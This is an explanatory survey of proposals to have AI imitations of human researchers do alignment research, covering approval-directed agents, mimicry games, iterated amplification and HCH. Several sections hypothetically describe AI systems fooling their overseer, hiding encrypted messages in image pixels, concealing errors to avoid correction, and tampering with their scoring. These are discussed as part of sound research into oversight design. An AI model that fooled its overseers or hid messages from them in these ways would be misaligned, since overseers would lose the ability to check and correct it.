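# Proposals to Have Imitations of Human Researchers Do Alignment Research, 2015 to 2025

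## What imitating a researcher means and why it was thought safe

AI alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems try to do what their developers or users intend, and to check whether a given system does so. Since about 2015, several people in the field have proposed giving much of this work to AI systems that copy human researchers or predict what they would write. They hoped these systems would be roughly as safe as the researchers they imitated, and far more numerous.

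Much alignment research looks like other work in machine learning. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) lists writing code, running experiments, designing evaluations and red teaming (attacking a system to find out how it fails). In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls this the empirical part. He distinguishes it from a conceptual part, where neither experiment nor proof can settle a question and people have to rely on "just thinking about it". One such question is whether good behaviour under human supervision is evidence of good behaviour without it.

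Few people do either kind. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. His fitted growth rate is 21% a year. The count is rough, and one commenter inferred from its past revisions that it might be 50 to 100% too low. Another commenter estimated that capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, grows 30 to 40% a year. The fear of a shortage is based more on a feedback loop that Carlsmith describes than on the headcount. In this loop, AI systems speed up the building of more capable AI systems while safety work is left to people, who are "slow, and scarce" and will run out of time unless the safety problem turns out to be small.

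### Copying a researcher and rewarding one

Imitation learning trains a system to act or write as a human would in the same situation. The training data consists of situations $s$ and the actions $a$ that people took in them. For a researcher, $s$ might be everything on the screen and $a$ the next line typed. The system's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, assigns a probability to every possible action in a situation, and training selects the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability.

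That is the same as bringing the policy as close as possible to the human's own distribution of actions, $\pi_H$, as *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) sets out. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which compares one probability distribution with another:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_H \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_H(a|s)\log \pi_H(a|s) \;-\; \sum_a \pi_H(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$$

The first sum depends only on the human, so training cannot change it. The second is the average log-probability the policy assigns to the human's actions. Raising it lowers the divergence, which reaches zero only when the two distributions match.

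Suppose a researcher whose program has crashed reads the error log 80% of the time and simply reruns the program the other 20%. A policy that does each half the time has a divergence of about 0.19 from the researcher, and one that matches the 80/20 split has a divergence of zero. The best imitator therefore also reruns the program 20% of the time, even though this may well be a bad habit. The divergence is averaged only over situations the human actually met, so the objective doesn't directly constrain behaviour in other situations.

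Imitation was already common in machine learning when the proposals began. Paul Christiano, whose proposals are the earliest covered here, pointed out in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. He named reinforcement learning (RL) as the main exception. An RL system learns from a reward alone, without the expert's actions that an imitation learner gets as training labels, so it is trained to produce whatever earns a high reward, whether or not a human would have done it.

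To train a model to imitate researchers, a laboratory records them at work, for example while they build detectors that flag a chatbot's false answers. The recordings include their searches, code, notes and abandoned attempts, and the model is trained to predict each next step. When asked to build a detector for a new chatbot, the model then does roughly what those researchers would do. It gathers examples, tries a simple classifier and, if the researchers were careful, looks for a flaw in the data when the accuracy seems too good.

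To produce a detector of false answers by RL, the laboratory writes a program that scores any detector on 10,000 answers whose truth the laboratory already knows. The system submits detectors, and training reinforces whatever led to high scores. Nobody has to demonstrate how to build a detector, and the system may find a method that no researcher had thought of. But if the false answers in the test set happen to be longer, a detector that only measures length will score well and be useless elsewhere.

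Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and persistent critic of alignment proposals, gave a more sinister example in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). If a system is rewarded for producing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, it is easy to verify that the program solves the cube, but much harder to verify that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. Yudkowsky granted that exact imitation would avoid this difficulty, because the output would have the same properties as the human's own work. Christiano agreed, but said he thought perfect imitation was implausible and was not counting on it.

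### Nothing the person would not do

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its chief advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not plan to take over the world unless its user would have done so in its place. Anyone can follow this safety argument without knowing how the system works inside.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the argument most confidently in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An advanced imitation learner should imitate people well, and a system that gained total control and accepted extinction would be a conspicuously poor imitation of anyone.

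Christiano objects that even a good imitation is not exact. He imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds in 95% of trials and topples the pile in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can topple them just as the person does. No recording contains a ten-second success, so the robot gains nothing by assigning probability to one, and the robot that scores best as an imitator topples the pile every time. A model of a researcher might likewise reproduce the dead ends better than the insights. Michael Cohen disagreed in a comment under his own post *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), arguing that a decent predictor will learn every human skill it is able to learn, and that asking for the slow success is asking for something other than imitation. That seems right, but it doesn't refute Christiano's main point that when a system cannot imitate a person exactly,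 its behavior depends on how it approximates them.

The kind of error in an imitation matters more than the amount. Yudkowsky was fairly content with a copy that behaves exactly like Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber". He gave no credit to a copy that passes for human in conversation, since passing rules out only the faults a human judge can detect. The KL score does not separate these cases. A policy could match the researcher perfectly except that, once in 10,000 decisions, it does something the researcher would never do. Its divergence would be $-\log(0.9999)$, or about 0.0001, which in practice is hard to tell from zero.

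### Speed and number

If the copy is good enough, it has an advantage that no human researcher has. Cohen gave two reasons for optimism about imitations: they could run much faster than a person thinks, and there could be very many of them. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do

$$1{,}000 \times 10 = 10{,}000$$

researcher-years of work in one calendar year. That is nearly 17 years of work for the field of 600 people that McAleese counted.

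Neither factor is unusually high for the wider literature on human-level AI. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained it can then run a great many copies. In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky calculated from one set of cost estimates that several hundred million copies could run for about a year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) of millions of instances running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that a laboratory could multiply its number of artificial researchers by about 20 within hours or weeks.

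The multiplication is valid only if the copies work as well as the original and experiments do not slow them down. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of their time waiting for experiments that cannot run any faster. Each copy then needs 0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46 years to do what took the person one year, so the thousand copies do about 2,200 researcher-years of work in a year instead of 10,000. Even if they thought infinitely fast, they would do only 2,500. These figures also require enough computers for all thousand copies to run their experiments at once.

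Nobody knows how tight that last limit is. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), tried to estimate how well extra research labour can substitute for computing power in AI research. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, which supports the case for running many copies of a researcher. Their other model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and in that model extra labour achieves little without more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive.

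Conceptual alignment research needs few experiments, so this limit mostly doesn't apply to it. Carlsmith also thinks its quality is the hardest to judge. The copies could therefore face the fewest constraints on the work that people are least able to check. Running many copies also makes rare faults common. If the thousand copies each make 1,000 decisions a day, a departure that occurs once in 10,000 decisions happens a hundred times a day.

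### Inner alignment and competitiveness

The terms outer alignment and inner alignment also recur throughout the debate. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) grades each proposal partly on whether its training objective is a good one, which he calls outer alignment. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective or has acquired an aim of its own. Even if "act as this researcher would" is an excellent objective, training may produce a system that acts that way for some other reason, and only as long as that reason holds.

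David Krueger thought imitation was especially exposed to this risk. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), he argued that human decisions come from planning, so a system that imitates them competently will probably contain a planner, and a planner can serve aims other than the human's. Cohen and Hutter reject this argument and five others that imitation is dangerous. They note that most of the six rely on a story about how part of the system could take over the whole, and they find each of those stories implausible.

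Competitiveness is whether a safer method is cheap and capable enough for developers to use instead of a less safe one. Hubinger divides it into the cost of training the system and the usefulness of the result. A safe imitation would not protect anyone from a dangerous system built years earlier. Yudkowsky expected imitation to be uncompetitive because copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, writing a program that beats the old Go master Shusaku is easier than writing one whose play a scholar could not distinguish from his.

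### Three things called imitation

Writers on these proposals have used "imitation" to mean at least three different things. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new training method makes a model more honest.

A system that copies a researcher's actions does the job as she would. It sets up a test, runs it, makes the kinds of mistakes she would make, and reports what it measured. The safety argument is simplest for this kind of system because a real person's conduct sets the standard for its behavior.

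A system may instead imitate a researcher who has AI help. Christiano suggested this to overcome human limits, with the person using one AI system while producing the examples that train the next. In Hubinger's version, called imitative amplification, a model learns to imitate a human who answers questions with access to the model itself, and the process repeats. The imitation can then reach conclusions that no unaided person would. Its safety depends on the human, the AI helpers, and whether the human still understands what they are doing together.

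A system may instead predict the text that a researcher would write. If asked for a report on a new method, it writes the report a researcher would probably have written, including a table of likely results, even though nobody has run the experiment. The report can contain a useful idea or a correct proof, but its measurements are guesses. The prediction is judged by how well it matches what people write, which includes the work of careless and dishonest authors.

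The earliest proposals did not aim specifically at alignment research. In *Act based agents*, Christiano describes general assistants that serve their users' short-term preferences. In 2019, Cohen asked whether enough fast imitations could stop anyone from building an unsafe AI, a task closer to policing than to research, though Wei Dai pointed in the comments to his own earlier discussion of using imitated humans to speed up philosophy. A year later, Hubinger listed help with future alignment research as one of three ways a safe advanced system might reduce the danger from AI. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made alignment research the main goal in a 2022 proposal that Carlsmith takes as his starting point. Leike proposed building a "minimum viable product" for alignment, a system just good enough at alignment research to take over the rest of the work.

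## Christiano's approval-directed and act-based agents

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that works out what a person would approve of and does that. Christiano proposed the idea in *Approval directed agents*, first posted on 1 December 2014 and later republished on the website Arbital. He asked whether powerful machines needed goals of their own at all, while most people thinking about AI safety were asking how to give them goals that humans could accept. He soon came to see imitation as closely related to approval, and by September 2015 he was trying to combine the two.

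### Hugh's ratings and Arthur's choices

Christiano's example has a human overseer called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. For each action available to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give after considering that action at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{Hugh}}(a)\big]$$

Here $r_{\text{Hugh}}(a)$ is Hugh's rating of action $a$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ratings Arthur thinks Hugh might give. Suppose Arthur works in a laboratory and an experiment produces a suspiciously good result. If Arthur predicts that Hugh would give 0.8 to checking the data, 0.6 to repeating the run and 0.1 to announcing the result, Arthur checks the data. Hugh doesn't have to be there, because Arthur acts on its prediction of a rating that Hugh almost never actually gives.

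How to build Arthur depends on what components are available. In the easiest case Christiano considered, a question-answering system understands ordinary language, and the program uses it to predict what rating Hugh would give each candidate action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Without such a system, Arthur would have to learn what "approval" means from ratings Hugh actually gave. Christiano was less comfortable with that version and wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

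An agent built to win at chess looks for winning moves, whereas Arthur looks for moves that Hugh would think good. Arthur therefore won't play a winning sacrifice that still looks like a blunder to Hugh after long study. It also misses any move that Hugh would have admired but that Arthur fails to find. An action has to look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions.

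Arthur can still be useful even though Hugh could do the work himself, because the Hugh in the formula has resources that the real one lacks. He can oversee any number of agents, because the real Hugh spends no time on the ratings. He can think for hours about a choice that Arthur has to make in a second. He can also have assistants, powerful computers or even the benefit of hindsight, as long as Arthur can predict what he would conclude with them.

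Hugh can also rate much smaller steps. In chess, he could judge each choice about which line of play to examine next, rather than the move itself. If Arthur makes billions of these choices a second, and Hugh would endorse each one after careful thought, Arthur may play far better than Hugh can. The overseer can also improve through what Christiano called bootstrapping, in which Arthur might advise Hugh while he rates, help him specify a more capable overseer, or serve as the overseer of a more powerful successor.

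Christiano worried that an imagined Hugh who reflected for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide that he was living in a simulation. He thought it safer to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. Arthur can predict that answer more easily, but a few hours of thought raises the limit on quality less than longer reflection would.

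Hugh has to account for Arthur's uncertainty when he chooses his ratings. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by making his ratings reflect the harm of a collapse. If he would rate a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and waiting 0.995, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur waits. Hugh can also refuse to give a high rating to any crossing that Arthur makes without knowing that the bridge is safe.

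### When the overseer is wrong

Christiano thought approval-directed agents would "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work and somebody probably notices. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people who noticed it would change the goal. Arthur has no such reason unless Hugh would approve of hiding it. Hugh can also correct any part of Arthur's design, including the choice of overseer, because Arthur accepts whatever change Hugh would rate highly.

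An overseer who can be misled is a more serious problem than a lazy one. Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted rating, so if Hugh would misunderstand some harmful action and rate it highly, Arthur's search will tend to find that action. To prevent this, Christiano proposed that Arthur also carry out each step of its reasoning because Hugh would approve of that step. Hugh would not approve of a search for gaps in his own judgement. Christiano admitted that approval cannot direct every level of this process, because at the lowest level a computer just executes the next instruction. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without introducing goals inside it.

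Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a problem that remains even if Hugh is cleverer than Arthur. In one of their examples, a system learning to write novels can reword an existing novel, and a far more intelligent reader may never notice, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. In a more extreme example, a system that draws cats hides encrypted messages in the lowest-order bits of its pictures, which ought to look random anyway. An inspector without the recipient's private key has no effective way to tell these pictures from ordinary ones.

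Christiano had suggested that the system submit a report with each action, such as a list of the books a story draws on. Training would favour informative reports even when they lowered the story's own score. Taylor et al. thought it was unclear what form such a report should take, since the system might commit an offence nobody had considered. The same problem arises in research, where a paper on a new safety method can look excellent to a senior reviewer even though its author quietly tuned the method on the test data. So approval-direction already depended on someone's ability to check the work, although Arthur only predicted most of Hugh's checks and Hugh did not carry them out.

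The 2014 essay also contains an early version of the inner alignment worry. Christiano considered building Arthur by searching through many agents and keeping those that behaved well in tests. The search might select an agent that maximizes approval in the tests but not elsewhere, much as evolution produced humans who don't reliably maximize their number of offspring. He doubted that such a search could yield approval-directed agents and thought developers were unlikely to build AI that way.

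By 2016 he had changed his mind and thought that powerful search, including the gradient descent used to train neural networks, could probably produce such agents. He made this case his priority. *Concrete approval-directed agents* therefore starts from a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm. It also introduces a test that Christiano called scalability, which requires that an AI system reliably become more helpful as it becomes more capable.

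### Three act-based agents and the crater

Christiano came to see approval as one member of a family. He adopted Yudkowsky's suggestion of "act-based" as a name for it, and in *Act based agents* he lists three types:

- An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of.
- An imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take.
- A narrow value learner takes the action its user would prefer it to take.

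The imitation learner in this list follows an instruction the user would give, whereas the copycat in *Against mimicry* does what the user would do. In ordinary cases, all of these agents would act much alike. For example, if the user needs a table of results by noon, each would make it.

All three types serve preferences about what happens next and leave the long-term aims to the user. Christiano used chess to show how preferences range from narrow to broad. A player may prefer to castle, to keep a bishop, to win the game, to earn respect for the research team that built the program, or to live a fulfilling life. He admitted he didn't know exactly what made a preference narrow, or how broad it could become before small errors turned dangerous.

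He argued that such agents would be safe because a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to know that the user would not approve of being killed, would not do it themselves, and would not want it. He pictured the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape in which the right one lies in a massive crater of others that are good enough. The designer would only have to get the agent somewhere into the crater, because from there it would ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and the user's answers would gradually move it towards the right interpretation.

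Yudkowsky was not persuaded. As Christiano described the objection, a system that predicts humans might generalize that they take whichever action maximizes expected utility, define "utility" slightly wrongly, and kill its users because its version of the theory recommended this. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human, and that a capable system should notice that it was bad or at least uncertain.

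Ryan Carey raised a different problem in a comment on the essay. He accepted the crater argument for agents that choose from roughly the range of actions people take. But an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action may choose one far outside that range, where a small error in its model of the user can be catastrophic. Taylor et al. describe a compromise called a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of actions. Its designer still has to define a range of actions in which a random choice is safe and one from the top 1% is likely to accomplish the task.

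Carey's point seems right, and it distinguishes between the kinds of agent Christiano proposes. An imitation learner samples from the actions a person might take, so it mostly chooses familiar ones. The crater protects an approval-directed agent less, because that agent searches for the action that would get the highest approval.

None of the three has more foresight than its user, which Christiano considered both their common drawback and part of the reason they were robust. The user therefore has to be roughly an intellectual peer of the system. He thought this was realistic, because users could get help from other act-based agents or delegate the job to people they trusted. Users could also be slower than the system, taking, for example, a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds.

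He also didn't expect the arrangement to last long. It had to hold at most until all contemporary thinking about AI was obsolete, when society might be ten or a hundred times as capable. He doesn't say in the essay who would do the new thinking, but people would by then be working with act-based agents, which would presumably do much of the research on what should come next. The original design would then have to be safe only long enough for its users to find a better one.

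### The robot that always drops the blocks

Christiano thought he could answer several obvious objections to copying a person. One was that it may be unclear what it means for a person to be in a machine's situation. He suggested having the person operate the machine by remote control, so that both produce outputs in the same format. He considered the problem illustrated by the block-stacking example in *Against mimicry* to be the serious flaw.

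The robot in that example can stack the blocks slowly or fail, but it can't match the human's speed. Let $q$ be the probability that it stacks them slowly.

| Outcome | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks in 3 seconds | 0.95 | 0 |
| Stacks in 10 seconds | 0 | $q$ |
| Fails | 0.05 | $1-q$ |

In any pair of trials, the two do the same thing only if both fail, which happens with probability $0.05(1-q)$. The robot maximizes this by always failing, and it then matches the human 5% of the time. KL divergence, taken from the robot to the human, also favours constant failure:

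$$D_{KL}(\text{robot}\,\|\,\text{human}) = q\ln\frac{q}{0} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.05}$$

If $q$ is above zero, even one in a million, the first term is infinite, and so is the divergence, because the robot sometimes succeeds slowly and the human never does. If $q$ is zero, that term vanishes and the divergence is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The best mimic by this measure is therefore a robot that fails every time, since only that robot has a finite divergence.

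Imitation learning normally uses the divergence in the other direction, $D_{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{robot})$. This can't rank the robots, because it is infinite for every value of $q$: the robot never produces the outcome that the human produces 95% of the time. In practice, a trained model rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero. If it gives the fast success one chance in a million, the divergence is about 12.93 nats when the model puts all the remaining probability on failure, and about 12.96 when it splits the remainder evenly between failure and slow success. Training would still push the model slightly towards failure.

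Christiano adds that the robot is hardest to tell from the human when it always fails, but whether this is true depends on the test. Suppose a judge watches a single trial and guesses whether the player was the human or the robot, each being equally likely. The best possible judge is right 97.5% of the time against the robot that always fails. The same judge does no better against a robot that stacks slowly in 95% of trials. On this test, the two robots are equally hard to tell from the human, but that still gives the robot no reason to succeed.

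The human wants the slow success, which, as Cohen objected, is not imitation. Christiano's fallback was to have the robot maximize something after all. It could infer what the human was trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could seek a high score from a rater who judges how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. The rater would be happy if the robot took ten seconds. But using a rater brings back the danger that the robot will find actions that fool the rater.

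### Meeting halfway

Christiano expected practical AI systems to be powerful in some respects and worse than people in others, so a system might be able to manipulate its user before it could imitate one. Approval would then be unsafe and imitation would not work. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, which the bibliography of Taylor et al. dates to 19 September 2015, he proposed that the human instead perform the task in a way the machine could copy.

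The proposal is a game with three players. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task, and an AI evaluator called Eva tries to tell whose work is whose. Arthur is rewarded only for passing as Hugh. Hugh tries to pass as Arthur, but he must always complete the task. The design extends generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake examples and another learns to detect them. Hugh takes the place of the real examples, but unlike a fixed dataset, he makes himself easier to imitate.

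In the blocks example, Hugh would learn that Eva identifies him by his speed, so he would slow down. Once he takes ten seconds, Arthur can match him by succeeding at the task.

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a video game in which Hugh, the human, sometimes collects a star that Arthur, the AI, cannot learn to collect. Eva, which is trained to tell the two apart, learns that whoever collects a star is human. If Arthur trains to satisfy that rule, it may chase stars and finish with very few points, even though it could have matched Hugh's score by other means. So Hugh inspects Eva's rule, stops collecting stars, and looks for other ways to score. Eva then retrains to find another difference.

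The method can teach Arthur only what Christiano called the "intersection" of the two players. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, their intersection can't move at all. Training gets stuck if Eva labels every way of completing a task either "Hugh" or "Arthur", and Hugh can't find a method labelled "Arthur" and Arthur can't find one labelled "Hugh". The intersection can do the task only if Eva can't learn to label methods this way.

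This could be a severe limit for research. Suppose Hugh finds errors in an argument by intuition, and Arthur finds them by testing thousands of variations. Both methods are useful, but if neither player can use the other's, Arthur learns nothing about finding errors from the game. Christiano accepted that the intersection of their abilities might be much weaker than either player's alone, and that he would need bootstrapping to get beyond it. He was less certain that bootstrapping would work here than with approval-directed agents.

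In exchange, the game gives Arthur no reason to pursue results in the world. Only Hugh chooses methods for what they achieve, while Arthur and Eva are trying to win a guessing game. Eva may also catch catastrophic actions. Hugh is very unlikely to take one, so if Eva recognizes one, that is good evidence that it came from Arthur, and Arthur does better by avoiding them.

The method depends heavily on how well Eva can judge. Taylor et al. note that an evaluator that can judge grammar but not content will train its opponent to write grammatical sentences, whether or not they are correct. Hugh also has to understand Eva's judgements well enough to change his behaviour in response. Christiano suggested that Eva might give detailed feedback or learn to explain its guesses.

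Playing the game for every decision would take too much human time, so Arthur's chosen action would usually go ahead without it. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspected a mistake, the process would pause before Arthur's action took effect. Hugh would study the situation without seeing that action and produce his own. Eva would then guess which action was Hugh's, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, and Arthur would get the opposite score. Because Eva might judge any decision, Arthur would have to prepare for the test every time.

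Like Yudkowsky, Christiano thought that copying how someone does a job is often harder than doing the job another way. He considered this the key problem with mimicry, but he didn't expect it to get radically worse as AI improved. Taylor et al. were less sure. They suggested that a system might need a detailed psychological model of an engineer to imitate that engineer designing a new type of jet engine, and that training the system to do engineering directly could be much easier.

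### Byrnes's reassessment in 2026

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, returned to these ideas on 18 March 2026 in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, the training method Christiano later hoped to use to build approval-directed agents. Byrnes has always doubted that IDA would work very well, and he wanted to find out whether the idea of approval was worth keeping without it.

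In 2018, Abram Demski compared approval-direction to a fix for agents that tamper with their own scoring functions. An agent that maximizes the output of a scoring function can edit the function so that it always gives a high score. Designers can prevent this by having the agent score each plan with the current, unedited function, which gives no credit for the editing. Similarly, an agent that maximizes a human's eventual verdict can deceive or brainwash the human. In Demski's reading, approval-direction prevents this in the same way, because the human judges the plan in his present state of mind and objects to any plan to brainwash him.

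No human overseer could judge all the plans an AI would need to consider. Byrnes estimates that a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, and an AI doing enough work to matter might need billions or trillions of evaluations. It would have to use a learned substitute for the overseer, whose judgments will sometimes differ from the real person's. The limit that Christiano described in 2014 also applies. If the AI is inventing a technology that depends on concepts no living person has, an imitation of a living person can't tell whether the AI's plans are good.

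Byrnes adds an example from human psychology. Alex is proud of being honest, partly because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest and enjoy the praise, but as soon as he considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the plan loses its appeal. The imagined Hugh judges Alex's plans before Alex acts on them, as the overseer does in Demski's reading. Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. He concedes that Alex may deceive Hugh anyway.

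The example suggests that a capable mind can work this way at least some of the time, which is more than Christiano could show in 2014. It doesn't show how to give an AI the right imagined overseer. One reader asked what would correct Alex if the approval he imagined drifted away from what was good. The same reader suspected that the most gifted people choose mathematics over philosophy because its results are easier for others to judge. If so, approval may work badly among humans too in the fields where work is hardest to judge, including conceptual alignment research. Byrnes replied that he was claiming only that if a few people sometimes act like Alex, then a brain can do it, and he can try to learn how. When he wrote the post, he had no plan for building an AI that would act like Alex.

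## Amplification: imitating a human who has AI assistants

A system that copies a researcher does no better than the researcher, and an approval-directed agent does only what its overseer can recognize as good. Christiano tried to get past both limits by giving the human AI assistants. A new model learns to match what the human and the assistants produce together, copies of it become the next assistants, and the process repeats. He called this iterated amplification. Ajeya Cotra (2018) summarized the scheme in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* and named it IDA.

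Cotra presents amplification as a way to avoid the trade-off between the safety of imitation and the greater abilities that training on results can produce. The method is supposed to use only narrow training, such as imitation, and still far exceed human ability.

### The loop

Cotra's example is a personal assistant. A human, H, trains a model, A[0], by demonstrating the job, which includes reading instructions, writing emails and arranging meetings. A[0] works roughly as H would, but faster, and many copies of it can run at once. H then takes on a harder version of the job and delegates parts of it to copies of A[0]. One copy looks for a meeting time, another chooses the client's lunch, a third balances the client's budget, and H combines their results. Cotra calls H and the copies together Amplify(H, A[0]). This group is slower and more expensive than A[0] alone, but it makes better decisions.

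The next step, distillation, trains a single model, A[1], to give quickly the answers that Amplify(H, A[0]) gives slowly. Copies of A[1] replace the old assistants, and the loop continues:

$$A[n+1] = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, A[n])\big)$$

H has the same role in every round and never does more than one person's share of the work. Only the assistants improve. A[0] can be useless, because H can ignore it, and A[1] then learns to imitate H working alone. A commenter on Cotra's post calculated that if A[0] is a rock and H has two assistants in each round, A[n] imitates a group of $2^n-1$ people. That is one person after the first round, three after the second and 1,023 after the tenth.

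Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. Its neural network suggested moves, a search that consulted the network many times found better ones, and training taught the network to predict what the search would choose. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reports that the program needed only 36 hours to surpass the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and suggests that the same loop could make language models much more capable.

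Amplification has no score like the one in Go, where the rules determine who won and a search that went wrong would lose games. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) explain in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that the only definition of a good answer is implicit in how H divides a question and combines the replies. If H's standards get distorted in one round, nothing outside the loop corrects them in the next.

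The safety argument is therefore an induction. If A[n] is trustworthy and H uses it sensibly, the two together should be trustworthy, and if distillation adds nothing new, A[n+1] should be too. Cotra says that amplification and distillation must both preserve alignment reliably. She adds that at least some people, given enough time, memory and assistants like themselves, must be able to solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. She says these conditions seem necessary but are probably not sufficient.

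### Copying the answer or winning approval

Distillation can work in two ways. In imitative amplification, the amplified human answers a question and the model learns to give the same answer. In approval-based amplification, the model answers first, the amplified human rates the answer, and training reinforces highly rated answers. The second method gives Christiano's approval-directed agent a better-equipped overseer.

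Suppose a laboratory wants a plan for testing whether a chatbot lies. An imitative model writes the plan that a researcher with AI assistants would have written. The argument for its safety is that a good enough copy has the intentions of the people it copies. An approval-based model writes the plan that such a researcher would rate highest, and the argument for its safety is only that a well-assisted researcher would notice if something were wrong with the plan.

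Hubinger saw advantages in the approval method. People often find it easier to judge an idea than to have one, so a model trained on ratings might learn faster and propose things no human would have thought of. It might also propose convincing but worthless ideas, and training directly rewards it for fooling H. He couldn't find a simple description of what perfect training would produce, because each model would be trained to get the approval of a human who relied on an older model, which had been trained the same way. One possible fix he noted is for the human to decide on an answer before seeing the model's and rate only how close the two are, which turns approval back into imitation.

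The imitative method has the simpler safety argument, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need a reward learned from the amplified human instead. The robot in *Against mimicry* that always drops the blocks suggests why. An amplified human is better than the model by design, so the model often can't reproduce the human's answers. A rater could reward a simpler answer that was also good, whereas a measure of similarity might give a higher score to a poor answer that looked more like the human's.

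### HCH and the size of the tree

Christiano calls the ideal result of imitative amplification HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers every question exactly as that person would with the help of the same machine. The person can therefore consult a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Hubinger points out that training would reach HCH only with unlimited data, model capacity and time.

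A finite piece of the tree is already large. Suppose each person asks ten subquestions, the tree has four levels below the top, and everyone works for one hour. The answer then takes

$$1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 + 10{,}000 = 11{,}111$$

hours of thought, or about five and a half years of full-time work. A fifth level raises this to 111,111 hours. The people on the bottom level do 90% of the work, and each of them sees only a small question.

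The loop avoids running the whole tree. A[0] is useless, so A[1] imitates one person working alone for an hour. A[2] imitates a person with ten A[1] assistants, which amounts to 11 hours of work, and the next three rounds reach 111, 1,111 and 11,111 hours. Five rounds are enough, and each training example takes one hour of H's time and ten calls to the current model. This assumes that distillation loses nothing.

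Each person in this tree has at most an hour to work. A researcher who would normally spend a month learning a subject has to divide the learning among people who each start from what H already knows and can pass on only what they write down.

Hubinger argued that HCH could be safe because it consists entirely of people, and developers can choose those people and tell them how to work. Any effort in the tree towards a goal should then come from them. He accepted that they might still carry out a harmful policy together, by accident or on purpose. He also mentioned memetic selection, in which ideas spread through the tree because they are good at spreading, whether or not they are true.

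### One question, two levels down

Suppose a chatbot has told the truth in every supervised test, and a researcher has an hour to decide whether this is good evidence that it will be honest when nobody is checking. She has imitations of herself to help. Part of her tree might look like this:

- Can the chatbot tell a test from ordinary use?
  - How does the wording of the tests differ from that of real users?
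  - If someone asks it to sort prompts into tests and real requests, how often is it right?
- What did its training reward?
  - For which prompts did the raters check the facts?
  - How often did a false answer get a high rating?
- What kinds of system would produce this record?
  - What motives other than honesty would lead to honest answers in tests?
  - How likely is training to produce each of them?

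The first two branches split well into subquestions, as long as somebody has run the tests and kept the records. Each subquestion concerns a limited set of prompts or ratings, and more assistants can read more of it. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for this kind of work. H can look at small parts of a document too long for one person to read, and can split a question until each piece depends on a few isolated facts.

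The last subquestion requires what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, and it is much harder to divide. Researchers disagree about which motives training tends to produce, and no one knows of a list of smaller questions whose answers would settle the matter. A thousand imitations with an hour each may all return versions of the same guess.

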